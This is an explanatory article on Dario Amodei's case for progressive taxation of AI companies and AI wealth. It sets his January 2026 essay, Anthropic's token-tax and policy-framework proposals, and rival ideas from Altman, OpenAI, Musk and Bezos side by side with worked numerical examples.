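# Dario Amodei's support for progressive taxation of AI companies and AI wealth

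## What did Amodei write about taxing AI wealth in January 2026?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports progressive taxation because he expects AI to concentrate wealth in a few hands. Progressive taxation takes a larger share from those with more income or wealth. He made the case in January 2026, in a short passage of a very long essay on the dangers of AI, and added that the tax might fall on AI companies in particular, which would include Anthropic.

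Amodei worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where as vice president of research he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the host's introduction in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He and six others founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The company's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, as Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

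Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26, 2026, as a darker companion to his 2024 essay on the good AI might do. He assumes a decent chance that "powerful AI" will arrive within a year or two. He defines this as systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies and working for days or weeks without supervision. He sorts the dangers into five groups: AI that pursues its own aims, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, economic disruption, and unforeseen side effects. He discusses tax under economic disruption, in a section called "Player piano".

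### Which tax?

Several quite different taxes can count as progressive, and they treat an AI fortune very differently. Take an invented founder with a salary of $1 million and shares that rise over the year from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. (The rates that follow are invented too.)

A progressive income tax might take 20% of the first $100,000 and 40% of the rest. A worker earning $50,000 would pay 20%, while the founder would pay $380,000, or 38% of a $1 million salary. But the founder also became $500 million richer, and the tax is less than a tenth of one percent of that gain.

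A capital gains tax falls on the profit from selling an asset, so founders normally owe nothing until they sell their shares. At a 20% rate, a founder who sells $100 million of shares that cost almost nothing owes about $20 million.

A wealth tax applies to what a person owns, even if the owner hasn't sold it or earned anything from it. At a 2% rate, the founder owes $30 million this year and a similar amount next year, and may have to sell shares to pay it.

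Governments can also tax the company, on either its profit or its revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue and no profit would owe nothing under a profit tax but $300 million under a 3% revenue tax. It may pass some of that on to customers through higher prices, which would make the revenue tax less progressive than it looks.

In January, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that Anthropic and most other companies that only built AI models were losing a great deal of money. A tax on their profits would therefore have raised almost nothing that year. But Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

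### Six sentences on tax

The tax passage is about 150 words long and closes a list of five responses to job loss. Amodei's first response is better data, because government statistics on AI and jobs lack detail and speed. Second, AI companies can steer business customers toward doing more with the same staff rather than the same with fewer. Third, employers can reassign people instead of laying them off, and perhaps, once companies are rich enough, keep paying people whose work no longer has economic value. The fourth is philanthropy. Amodei writes that wealthy individuals "have an obligation to help solve this problem", and he finds it sad that so many of them, especially in tech, have become cynical about giving.

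Amodei writes that Anthropic's seven co-founders have all pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In January, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion per founder, which makes the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. Their value rose with the company's, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put it at $112 billion in November, based on the price of the public share sale. Canelakes found that Anthropic's filing for the sale called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force and with timing, amounts and recipients still undecided.

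The founders can also give away most of their shares without giving away control. Under the structure that Sataua described before the sale, the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though a separate trust can appoint most of the board. A founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes even after giving away as much as 98% of the stake. This is slightly at odds with a line near the end of "Player piano", where Amodei writes that those at the front of the boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

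The pledge is still very large, but a donor, unlike a taxpayer, can choose the cause and the date and can have second thoughts. Amodei seems to accept that giving has limits, because he opens the passage on tax by saying that private action can help but a macroeconomic problem of this size will in the end need government.

Amodei's main claim, in his second sentence, is that progressive taxation is the natural policy response when an "enormous economic pie" is combined with high inequality because many people have no job or a badly paid one. He doesn't explain why, but the reasoning is easy to infer. If the gains from growth go to a few people, taxing them more heavily can make up everyone else's losses and still leave those few richer than they were. This depends on both conditions, since there would be much less inequality to correct if most people kept good jobs, and much less money to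 tax without the growth. Amodei expects both. He thinks sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible, and that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

Amodei wrote that the tax could be general or could fall on AI companies in particular, and he stated no preference. He cautioned that tax design is complicated and can go wrong in many ways, and said he does not support poorly designed tax policies. He then gave two arguments for the tax. He did not name a rate, a bill or a tax base (what the tax takes a percentage of). He also did not mention the 3% token tax, a levy on revenue from AI models, that he had suggested in May 2025.

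Just after the passage, Amodei describes all five responses as ways to buy time. He writes that AI will eventually be able to do everything, and he hopes that by then it will help people restructure markets. So he is offering the tax as a transitional measure, to be followed by a larger change that he does not define.

### The moral argument and the pragmatic one

Amodei makes the moral argument in one clause, writing that the extreme inequality he predicts would justify "a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". He doesn't say which grounds. One possibility is that a thousand dollars does more for someone out of work than for a trillionaire. Another is that people with great fortunes owe a debt to the society that made those fortunes possible. He attributes that feeling to Rockefeller and Carnegie later in the section, but uses it there to encourage giving.

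How much tax is justified depends on the reason for taxing. If the problem is hardship among the poorest, a fairly modest tax might be enough in a fast-growing economy, and beyond that the size of the largest fortunes wouldn't matter. If the gap itself is wrong, the case for taxing extends well past that point. Amodei doesn't answer those who believe people may keep whatever they acquire fairly. He says in the essay that he is not opposed to people making a lot of money, so he presumably doesn't object to large fortunes as such, but he doesn't state which principle justifies the tax.

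Amodei makes a pragmatic argument to the world's billionaires that it is in their interest to support a good version of the tax, because otherwise they will inevitably get "a bad version designed by a mob".

This argument gives no reason to think the tax is just, and Amodei doesn't claim that it does, since he offers it in addition to the moral case. A threat from a crowd is a reason to make whatever concession will calm the crowd, which might be a fair tax, an unfair one, or a few popular handouts. But the argument can persuade people who are unmoved by the moral case, which is useful if their support decides whether a bill passes.

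Even as an appeal to self-interest, Amodei's pragmatic argument to billionaires has gaps. Each billionaire gains from a well-designed tax whether or not they lobbied for it, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. "Good" is also ambiguous, because a version that is good for billionaires is cheap and predictable, and may not be good for someone who has lost a job. The weakest word is "inevitably", since the rich give way to an angry public only when they can't safely ignore it. Elsewhere in the same essay, Amodei warns that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could let a handful of people hold down a whole population. If he is right, the pragmatic argument may one day fail when the stakes are highest, because the billionaires who most need persuading would have little to fear from a mob.

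### Fortunes large enough to govern

Amodei treats concentrated political power as a separate problem from job loss. He argues that democracy rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, because governments have to pay attention to people whose work they need. If AI does the work, ordinary citizens lose that leverage, a small group of very rich people can steer policy, and the implicit bargain behind democracy may stop working. He worries that this has already begun.

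To show the scale, Amodei compares today's fortunes with those of the Gilded Age, the period of industrial fortunes in the late nineteenth century. John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of US GDP, which would be about $600 billion of today's roughly $30 trillion GDP. Elon Musk had already passed that share in January, with roughly $700 billion, or about 2.3%. By late May, the flotation of his company SpaceX looked as if it could help make him the first trillionaire, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), and $1 trillion would be about 3.3% of GDP. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the ratio mixes units, since wealth is a stock and GDP is a yearly flow, but he defends it as a reasonable benchmark. It probably is one for comparing eras.

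Amodei puts the total value of labor at $60 trillion a year. If an AI company supplied a quarter of that labor, worth $15 trillion, at 20% of what humans cost, its revenue would be $3 trillion a year. At ten times revenue, investors would value the company at $30 trillion, and he expects personal fortunes "well into the trillions" to follow.

The size of each personal fortune depends on who owns the shares. A founder with 10% of a $30 trillion company would have $3 trillion, five times the modern equivalent of Rockefeller's fortune. Anthropic's seven founders each hold a much smaller stake. Together they own 1.69 billion shares, about 9% of the company, which were worth about $140 billion at the November price. With the same stakes in a $30 trillion company, they would average around $400 billion each before giving anything away. GDP would also have grown by then, so their fortunes would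 be smaller relative to the economy than a comparison with today's GDP suggests. Even so, several people would hold fortunes on or beyond the Gilded Age scale.

Amodei says the government measures he described earlier, including taxes, and a revival of philanthropy can help with both job loss and concentrated power. That is partly true. Someone who lives on a payment funded by an AI tax has money but still no leverage, because the economy doesn't need that person's work and a later government could stop the payment. The two problems may also call for different taxes. A broad tax could raise the revenue a government needs to support people without jobs. To stop a few people from buying policy, the government has to shrink the largest fortunes, even if the money does little good afterwards. Timing also matters, though Amodei doesn't develop this point. If citizens are losing their leverage,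 they had better pass the tax while they still have some.

### The innovation objection

Amodei worries more about wealth becoming so concentrated that it breaks society than about taxes discouraging innovation. He is sympathetic to the standard objection that heavy taxes on great fortunes leave everyone poorer by weakening the incentive to invent and invest. He agrees that large rewards encourage growth "under normal conditions" and mentions the worry about killing the golden goose. But he doesn't expect conditions to be normal. He writes that "innovation is not the thing to worry about" when GDP is growing by 10 to 20% a year and single individuals hold appreciable fractions of it.

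Suppose a tax takes one percentage point off annual growth. After ten years, an economy that grows at 1% instead of 2% is about 9% smaller than it could have been, and one that grows at 14% instead of 15% is about 8% smaller. The proportional loss is nearly the same, but the slow economy has grown by only a tenth over the decade, while the fast one is 3.7 times its original size. So Amodei's reply works as a claim about what a very rich society can afford, but it gives no reason to think that the tax would be harmless.

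The argument also depends entirely on the growth forecast. At the 2 or 3% growth that rich countries are used to, the objection applies in full, and Amodei's wording suggests he would take it seriously. Lawmakers could write a tax that starts only when growth or inequality passes some threshold, but the January essay doesn't propose one.

### What Amodei told Axios

On the day the essay came out, the news outlet Axios interviewed Amodei and asked what Congress should do now. Axios' *Tuesday's science stories* (2026) reports that he wanted Congress to do three things: require AI companies by law to disclose their models' risks and bad behavior, stop the sale to China of chips and other American products that help it, and prepare to tax future AI trillionaires and redistribute the wealth.

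He was blunter in person. In remarks quoted in Business Insider's *Anthropic CEO warns tech titans not to dismiss the public's AI concerns*, he said AI leaders can't promise abundance, keep much of it, become trillionaires and expect no complaints. Unless they handle the matter properly, he warned, they would find "a mob coming for you". In the essay, he had warned of a mob designing a bad tax rather than coming for the rich themselves. He added that telling people nothing can or should be done would cause "a lot of discontent", as quoted in Mishra (2026), *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Chips To China Is Like Selling Nukes*.

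"I don't think this is the tax policies of old," Amodei said of the tax. "This is for a world where people are trillionaires." Business Insider noted that he didn't go into detail. According to *Dario Amodei's Blunt Message to Congress* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, he asked for "economically literate" policy and acknowledged that he stands to gain from the concentration he was describing. That admission makes his position more credible because he was inviting a tax on himself, though he didn't specify a rate.

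### What the essay leaves open

The January essay leaves nearly every decision about the tax to legislators. Amodei doesn't say whether the tax should start now or wait for the job losses, whether it should fall on people or companies, or what the government should do with the money. He also doesn't discuss what happens if one country taxes AI wealth and its owners move to another. He wrote about policy again in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

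Amodei also mentions wealth taxes late in "Player piano", well away from the tax passage, in the line that is hardest to interpret. He writes that a public backlash against AI is brewing and that much of it targets things that aren't really problems, such as datacenters' water use. He thinks some of the proposed solutions, "like datacenter bans or poorly designed wealth taxes", wouldn't address the real concerns. Six days before the essay appeared, he had called California's proposed tax on billionaires "poorly designed" but also "a great start", according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026).

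If the line is read strictly, Amodei opposes only bad wealth taxes, but he never describes a good one. AI founders hold their fortunes mostly in shares they haven't sold. An income tax doesn't apply to those shares, and a capital gains tax normally applies only when they are sold.

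## Which taxes have Amodei and Anthropic proposed?

Amodei and Anthropic have named at least six possible taxes since May 2025, nearly all as options for a future in which AI has put many people out of work. The most specific is the 3% token tax, which Amodei suggested eight months before the January essay.

### The 3% token tax

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei floated a token tax, named after the short pieces of text that models process. Each time someone used a model, the AI company would pay the government perhaps 3% of what it earned, and the government would redistribute the money in some way. Amodei said the tax was obviously not in his economic interest but would be "a reasonable solution to the problem" of mass job loss, which he had just predicted, with unemployment at 10 to 20%. So he favored the tax if his forecast came true, but he didn't offer it as a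 worked-out proposal.

A tax on revenue isn't quite the same as a tax on tokens. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists the two separately, and Amodei's version is a revenue tax. The difference matters when prices change. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, a 3% revenue tax comes to 30 cents, the same as a flat tax of 30 cents per million tokens. If the price falls to $1, the revenue tax falls to 3 cents, but the flat tax is still 30 cents and now adds 30% to the price.

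Axios reported that the token tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects. A 3% levy on the $3 trillion yearly revenue of the hypothetical AI company in Amodei's January essay would raise $90 billion a year, or roughly $330 per US adult, assuming the US taxed the company's worldwide revenue and kept all the money. At that rate, raising $1 trillion would take about 11 years. If AI supplied all labor at the same price, instead of a quarter of it, the levy would raise $360 billion a year, or about $1,300 per adult. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every US adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than the hypothetical company's entire revenue.

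The levy would raise much less today. It would have raised about $490 million, or less than $2 per adult, on Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

### Nine groups of ideas for study

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, which presents nine groups of policy ideas, most of them from outside researchers, sorted by how badly AI might disrupt the economy. Anthropic cautioned that the ideas "don't necessarily represent" its own positions. The only policy Anthropic said it had consistently advocated was faster permits for energy and computing infrastructure, which would help its own business grow.

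The tax proposals for mild disruption were modest. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center proposed letting companies deduct the full cost of job training at once, as they already can with AI systems. David Gamage, a tax policy expert, proposed closing corporate loopholes and dividing business taxes according to where customers live, which would make it harder to shift profits to tax havens.

Anthropic's post listed taxes on tokens and compute (the hardware and processing power that AI runs on) under moderate disruption, meaning measurable wage declines and job losses for large parts of the workforce. Anthropic wrote that such taxes "deserve serious study", even though they would directly reduce its revenue and profit. It commented more favorably on them than on any other new tax in the post, but it supported only studying them.

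Two more taxes were proposed for the fastest and most severe disruption. The first was a value-added tax, a tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production. Of the 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, only the US doesn't have one. The second was Gamage's "low-rate business wealth tax", which would tax the value of companies rather than their founders' fortunes. At a hypothetical rate of 0.1%, a company worth $1.5 trillion would owe $1.5 billion a year, even if it made a loss. Gamage argues that companies can manipulate their reported profits and dispute valuations, but would find it harder to escape a tax on profits and a tax on value at the same time.

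Some of these taxes aren't progressive. A value-added tax usually takes a larger share of income from poorer households, because they spend more of what they earn. It can still reduce inequality if the government spends the revenue on those households, but that differs from taxing the rich more heavily, which Amodei discussed three months later.

### When to tax tokens and when to tax compute

Anthropic took its account of token and compute taxes from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. Their paper *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI may gradually erode the two main things governments tax, labor income and human consumption. When it appeared, Korinek held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and his disclosure states that the company had no input. He has since joined Anthropic as its head of transformative AI economic studies, according to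 Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

Korinek and Lockwood expect labor income to shrink first. As long as humans still do most of the consuming, a government can tax what people buy instead of what they earn, for example with a tax on tokens sold to final users. This tax distorts choices by making AI services more expensive relative to everything else, so some people will buy less of them.

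The distortion is worse if businesses pay the tax too. Suppose a law firm uses AI to review contracts for a manufacturer. A tax on the firm's tokens raises its costs, then the manufacturer's, and then the price of the manufacturer's products. The firm may also go back to a slower method to avoid the tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, therefore want governments to distinguish final services from productive investment. A value-added tax does this by letting businesses reclaim the tax they paid on their inputs. Amodei's 3% levy, as he described it, would apply to business customers as well, so it isn't the kind of token tax their argument supports.

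Later, autonomous AI systems might produce most of the economy's value and use up a growing share of its resources. Human consumption would then be too small a part of the economy for taxes on it to fund the government. Korinek and Lockwood think it may make sense at that stage to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate, for instance through a tax on compute.

A compute tax slows investment, and the loss compounds. Korinek and Lockwood treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many trees to cut from a growing forest. If the stock of compute grows by 20% a year, taking 10 units today means having 12 fewer next year. The more heavily people discount the future, the higher the best rate is now. A government that taxes compute too early gives up growth when it could still raise the money by taxing consumption. Even Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong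 answer* calls the distinction between taxing final users and taxing computing resources important.

### The June essay and the Economic Policy Framework

Amodei wrote in the June essay that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. He wrote that if AI displaces many workers and permanently lowers the demand for labor, a significant fraction of them will probably need long-term income support. He didn't choose between the two taxes or suggest a rate. He didn't define "relevant companies", which might mean only AI developers or every company that replaces workers with AI.

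The phrase "progressive taxation" doesn't appear in the June essay. A higher capital gains tax would be progressive, since rich people own most shares, but it wouldn't apply to much of the wealth from AI. Under current US law, a founder who gives shares to charity generally owes no capital gains tax on them. If Anthropic's founders donate shares to keep their pledges to give away 80% of their wealth, the higher rate wouldn't apply to that 80%.

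The Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay sorts its recommendations for the US into three tiers, mainly by the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures | Tax measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants | Tax credits for employers who keep workers |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, aid to hard-hit industries, payments for basic needs | No new taxes |
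| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps a basic income | Several candidates for new taxes |

The tax credits in Tier 1 would reward companies that adopt AI but move their workers into substantially different roles instead of laying them off. The credits are an actual recommendation, but they would reduce companies' taxes. Anthropic acknowledges that the credits might prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud.

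Anthropic's main proposal for sharing wealth now is capital accounts, which are investment accounts that the government sets up so that citizens own part of the economy's growth. The company wants to extend these accounts from children to all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and to fund them partly with shares in AI companies. It doesn't specify who would supply the shares. If AI companies had to provide them for free, that requirement would amount to a tax paid in shares, and the government wouldn't have to wait for anyone to sell shares.

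New taxes appear only in Tier 3, where Anthropic writes that "we will need new revenue sources" but that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The candidates it lists are a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes, levies on AI use, and "digital dividends" paid for by taxing the digital sector. The levies on AI use could be based on tokens, compute or revenue, so Amodei's idea of a 3% levy remains one option among several, though Anthropic doesn't specify a rate. Anthropic supports paying in principle, saying it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" whatever the tax, but it doesn't define a fair share.

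### Why a falling labor share strains the tax system

Anthropic's argument for new revenue depends on the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers. The US taxes labor at substantially higher effective rates than capital, so when income shifts from workers to owners, the government collects a smaller share of national income.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. A 25% tax on labor income raises 15 and a 10% tax on capital income raises 4, for a total of 19. If AI raises output to 150 and owners receive all of the gain, workers still receive 60 and pay 15, while owners receive 90 and pay 9. Revenue rises to 24 but falls from 19% to 16% of output.

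The government in this example collects 5 more than before, so it is short of funds only if its costs have risen by more than that. They easily could if many people need income support for years. To collect 19% of output again, it would have to raise the tax on capital income from 10% to 15%. Displacement without growth would be much worse. If output stayed at 100 and workers received only 40 of it, revenue would fall to 16 just as more people needed help.

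In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published a scenario close to the first case. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes its most extreme version, in which GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI and the labor share falls from 60% to 45.2%. Total labor income hardly changes, because the larger economy offsets labor's smaller share. At the invented tax rates above, revenue would rise from 19 to about 22 but fall as a share of output, from 19% to about 17%.

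Tabarrok, an economist, takes this as evidence that labor income needn't fall when labor's share does. He is right about total labor income, but some workers can lose a lot even if the total is stable. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches nearly 12%, and white-collar employment falls by more than 20%.

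### Unemployment or inequality?

Amodei's condition for the tax in January was extreme inequality in a fast-growing economy, while Anthropic's in June was mainly unemployment. If nearly everyone kept a job at stagnant pay while a few owners became trillionaires, Amodei's January argument would justify a tax, but an unemployment rate of 5% would leave the country in Tier 1.

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12%, which is above the Tier 2 level but below the historical peaks of about 25% in 1933 and nearly 15% for a month in 2020. Labor's share falls by a quarter in that scenario, but the country still does not reach the tier with new taxes. Even 20% unemployment, the top of Amodei's May 2025 forecast, is lower than the 1933 peak. The US rate in September 2026 was 4.1%, as Zhao (2026) reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

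Anthropic uses unemployment because the public understands the number and the government publishes it regularly. The company also advises governments to watch wages and labor's share of income, because people may keep their jobs while the pay and quality of the work decline. A government that followed this advice might act before unemployment reached a record, but Anthropic doesn't give thresholds for these other signals.

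Waiting for record unemployment also fits poorly with Anthropic's reasoning about capital accounts. Anthropic wants to start the accounts before disruption is visible so that they have time to grow. Taxes need lead time too, because Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei complains in the June essay. If Congress began writing a tax in Tier 3, it might finish long after people needed the money. Nobody yet knows which companies will profit most from AI, which is a reason to wait, but lawmakers could pass a tax in advance that takes effect only at a set level of unemployment or inequality.

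### A tax to discourage automation

At Harvard on September 24, 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, gave a different reason for a token tax. Zhao reported that he compared it to a carbon or tobacco tax, as a way to discourage companies from adopting too much AI. He also said that if labor's share of income falls, governments should consider other taxes, such as consumption taxes.

Amodei had presented the token tax as a way to raise money. That aim conflicts with discouraging AI use, because the more a tax discourages use, the less it collects. A 3% tax would discourage very little. At the prices assumed in the January essay, a task that costs $100 with a human costs $20 with AI, and the tax would add 60 cents. To wipe out the saving, it would have to add $80, a rate of 400%.

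### Tax among Anthropic's other policies

Anthropic has been much more specific about AI safety than about tax. Amodei writes in the June essay that the company helped pass transparency laws for AI developers in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315). He also called two pending bills on chip exports, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step toward tighter controls.

Anthropic wrote a legislative proposal for testing AI models. Independent evaluators would test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Quartz (2026) reported that companies that broke the rules would pay civil penalties tied to their global annual revenue, rising with repeated violations. Anthropic did not make a similar proposal for how the government should tax AI companies.

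In November, Amodei (2026) outlined further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five principles, none of which is a tax: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

One explanation is urgency, since Amodei argues that the safety risks have already arrived and mass unemployment has not. Anthropic also knows more about testing models than about designing taxes. A less flattering explanation is that a tax would cost the company money every year. But its safety positions also carry risks for the company, which warned investors in its October prospectus that they could bring "political backlash", as reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

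Alongside the framework, Anthropic committed $200 million of its own money to research trials and evaluations of promising public policies, and $150 million to a national fellowship program for people early in their careers. The total of $350 million is 35 times the $10 million it had announced for its economic research program in 2025, but less than the roughly $490 million that the 3% token tax would have cost Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

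## Is the position unusual for the head of an AI company?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for taxes on the wealth AI creates before Amodei did. Altman published a tax plan in March 2021, four years before Amodei suggested a 3% token tax. The plan was larger and more detailed than anything Amodei has proposed.

### Altman's plan of 2021

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) expected software to take over more and more of people's work and shift power from labor to capital. He wrote that taxing income progressively "hasn't worked very well" against inequality, and that it would work much worse once many jobs created little economic value. So he wanted to tax companies and land, where he expected most of the value to end up.

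Every company above a certain valuation would give 2.5% of its market value each year, in shares, to an "American Equity Fund". Private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value each year in dollars. The fund would distribute dollars and shares to every citizen over 18.

Altman put the value of US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double within a decade and that the tax would reduce their value by 15%. A 2.5% tax on the resulting $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, which Altman calculated as about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. By comparison, a 3% levy on the giant AI company that Amodei imagines in the January essay would raise $90 billion.

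Most people would receive more under Altman's plan than they paid in tax. A single adult who owns land worth $200,000 would owe $5,000 and receive $13,500, and would lose money only if the land were worth more than $540,000. Shareholders would bear the company tax, and the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. So the plan is progressive in effect, even though Altman had given up on the progressive income tax.

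The 15% figure looks optimistic. A plot that earns $4,000 a year in rent and sells for $100,000 returns 4%. A buyer who still wants 4% after paying the new tax would offer about $61,500, or 38% less. If company and land values both fell that far, the yearly payment would still be large, at a little under $10,000.

Companies would pay by issuing new shares to the fund, so founders would not have to sell any, but their stakes would shrink. Someone who started with 10% of a company would have about 7.8% after ten years. Altman preferred this to a profit tax because companies can disguise their profits, defer them or move them offshore. At the $1.5 trillion valuation from Anthropic's public offering, Altman's tax would take $37.5 billion worth of the company's shares in a year. The 3% token tax would cost Anthropic about $1 billion a year at its early 2026 revenue.

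Altman also said when the tax should start, which Amodei didn't do in January. The rate would begin low and reach 2.5% only after GDP had grown by 50%. GDP had last taken 13 years to grow that much, but it would take roughly two to four years at the 10 to 20% annual growth that Amodei thinks possible. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework ties new taxes mainly to unemployment instead.

Altman acknowledged that companies might move abroad, which he hoped to prevent by taxing any company that earned enough of its revenue in America. He thought the larger problem was that companies would have a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it, and he didn't offer a fix for that.

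Sam Altman called his plan a conversation starter, and he discussed it the next year with the tax expert Bill Gale in the GovAI webinar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. He thanked Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, and Jack Clark, among others, for reviewing drafts. Both are co-founders of Anthropic, so at least two of its founders knew of the idea years before Dario took up the subject in public.

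### From a tax to a slice of compute

Altman was a longtime supporter of universal basic income and ran an experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, TechSpot reported. By 2024 he had a different idea, which he called "universal basic compute". On the All-In podcast, he suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power behind a future model such as GPT-7, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. People could use their share, resell it, or donate it to cancer research. He reasoned that a share in a very capable model might become worth more than money because its owner would hold part of the economy's productive power.

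In the quoted remarks, Altman doesn't say who would pay for the compute. If the government made AI companies provide it for free, it would be taxing them in computing power. If the government bought it from them, taxpayers' money would go to companies such as OpenAI. Either way, someone without a job would probably sell their slice to cover rent and food, so their income would rise and fall with the price of compute.

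### OpenAI's blueprint of April 2026

Ten weeks after Amodei's January essay, OpenAI released a 13-page policy blueprint. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, wrote that Altman "wants Washington to tax AI's winners". In the more cautious sentence that Angelo quotes, OpenAI wrote that policymakers "could" rely more on taxes on capital, such as higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income, or on "sustained AI-driven returns". OpenAI also suggested exploring "taxes related to automated labor".

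OpenAI's reason is close to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* describes the aim as sustaining public programs as labor income changes. A tax on automated labor could replace some of the lost wage taxes, but it would be hard to write because lawmakers could count the clerks a bank laid off but not those a new, highly automated bank never hired.

The blueprint also includes a "Public Wealth Fund", a type of sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund. It would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The fund is much like the one Altman described in 2021, but without the tax. Gardels adds Altman's 2.5% tax as the source of funding, but OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to seed the fund.

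When OpenAI announced the blueprint in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Anthropic went about as far two months later, when it listed possible taxes and said it wasn't ready to advocate any. So neither company is backing a particular tax. In a policy agenda from June, OpenAI (2026) committed to working with policymakers on a plan that "contemplates" tax modernization and public wealth funds. The agenda's passage on data centers encourages "industry-neutral" tax rules. A special tax on AI companies would not be industry-neutral, though OpenAI may have had only data centers in mind.

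By June there was also talk of OpenAI donating shares to start the fund. Industry sources guessed that the stake would be 1 to 5%, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). Altman met that month with Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the government to take 50%, and agreed with him that the public should own a stake in AI companies. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have been compulsory, and it would have taken as much in two years as a one-time donation of 5%, and about 22% in ten years.

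### Checks, tax cuts and shares that are hard to sell

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wants the federal government to send out checks large enough to count as "universal HIGH INCOME". Axios reported his argument that robots will produce so much that the checks won't cause inflation. There is some logic to this, because if an economy makes 15% more goods each year, the government can put roughly 15% more money into circulation without pushing up prices, and might not need a new tax to do it. But the growth would have to come first. The checks also wouldn't reduce the largest fortunes or the political power that comes with them, which worries Amodei.

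Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, disputes that taxing billionaires helps anyone else. He told CNBC in May 2026 that you could double his taxes and "it's not going to help that teacher in Queens". He would rather have the bottom half of earners pay no federal income tax. Bezos was responding to New York's plan to tax luxury second homes. The city comptroller expects that tax to raise $340 million to $510 million a year, according to Reason's *Jeff Bezos Is Right*. That is about $40 to $60 per New Yorker, so he has a point about that tax.

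Bezos is also right that one rich person's taxes provide little when spread across the country. A 2% wealth tax on a trillionaire would raise $20 billion, or about $75 per US adult. The case for taxing AI wealth depends on there being many such fortunes, or on taxing the companies behind them. Bezos's own remedy is small too. Reason, which sides with him, notes that about 40% of households already pay no federal income tax and that the bottom half pays very little in total.

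Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, would go further and exempt everyone who earns less than $100,000 from income tax, according to Fortune (2026). He also thinks AI could automate 80% of today's jobs by 2030. If that happened, an income tax cut would not help people who had lost their wages.

In January 2026, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called California's proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires "badly designed in so many ways" and said that taxing illiquid stock (shares that are hard to sell) was a "horrendous idea". *Tech CEOs, Founders React to Proposed California Billionaire Tax* (Cai, 2026) also quotes Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the defense company Anduril, who said more taxes would force founders like him "to sell huge chunks of our companies".

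A founder whose only asset is $10 billion of shares in a private company would owe $500 million under the California measure. The founder might struggle to find a buyer, and selling in a hurry could drive down the price. The measure would allow payment in five yearly installments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance, but the founder would still have to raise the cash.

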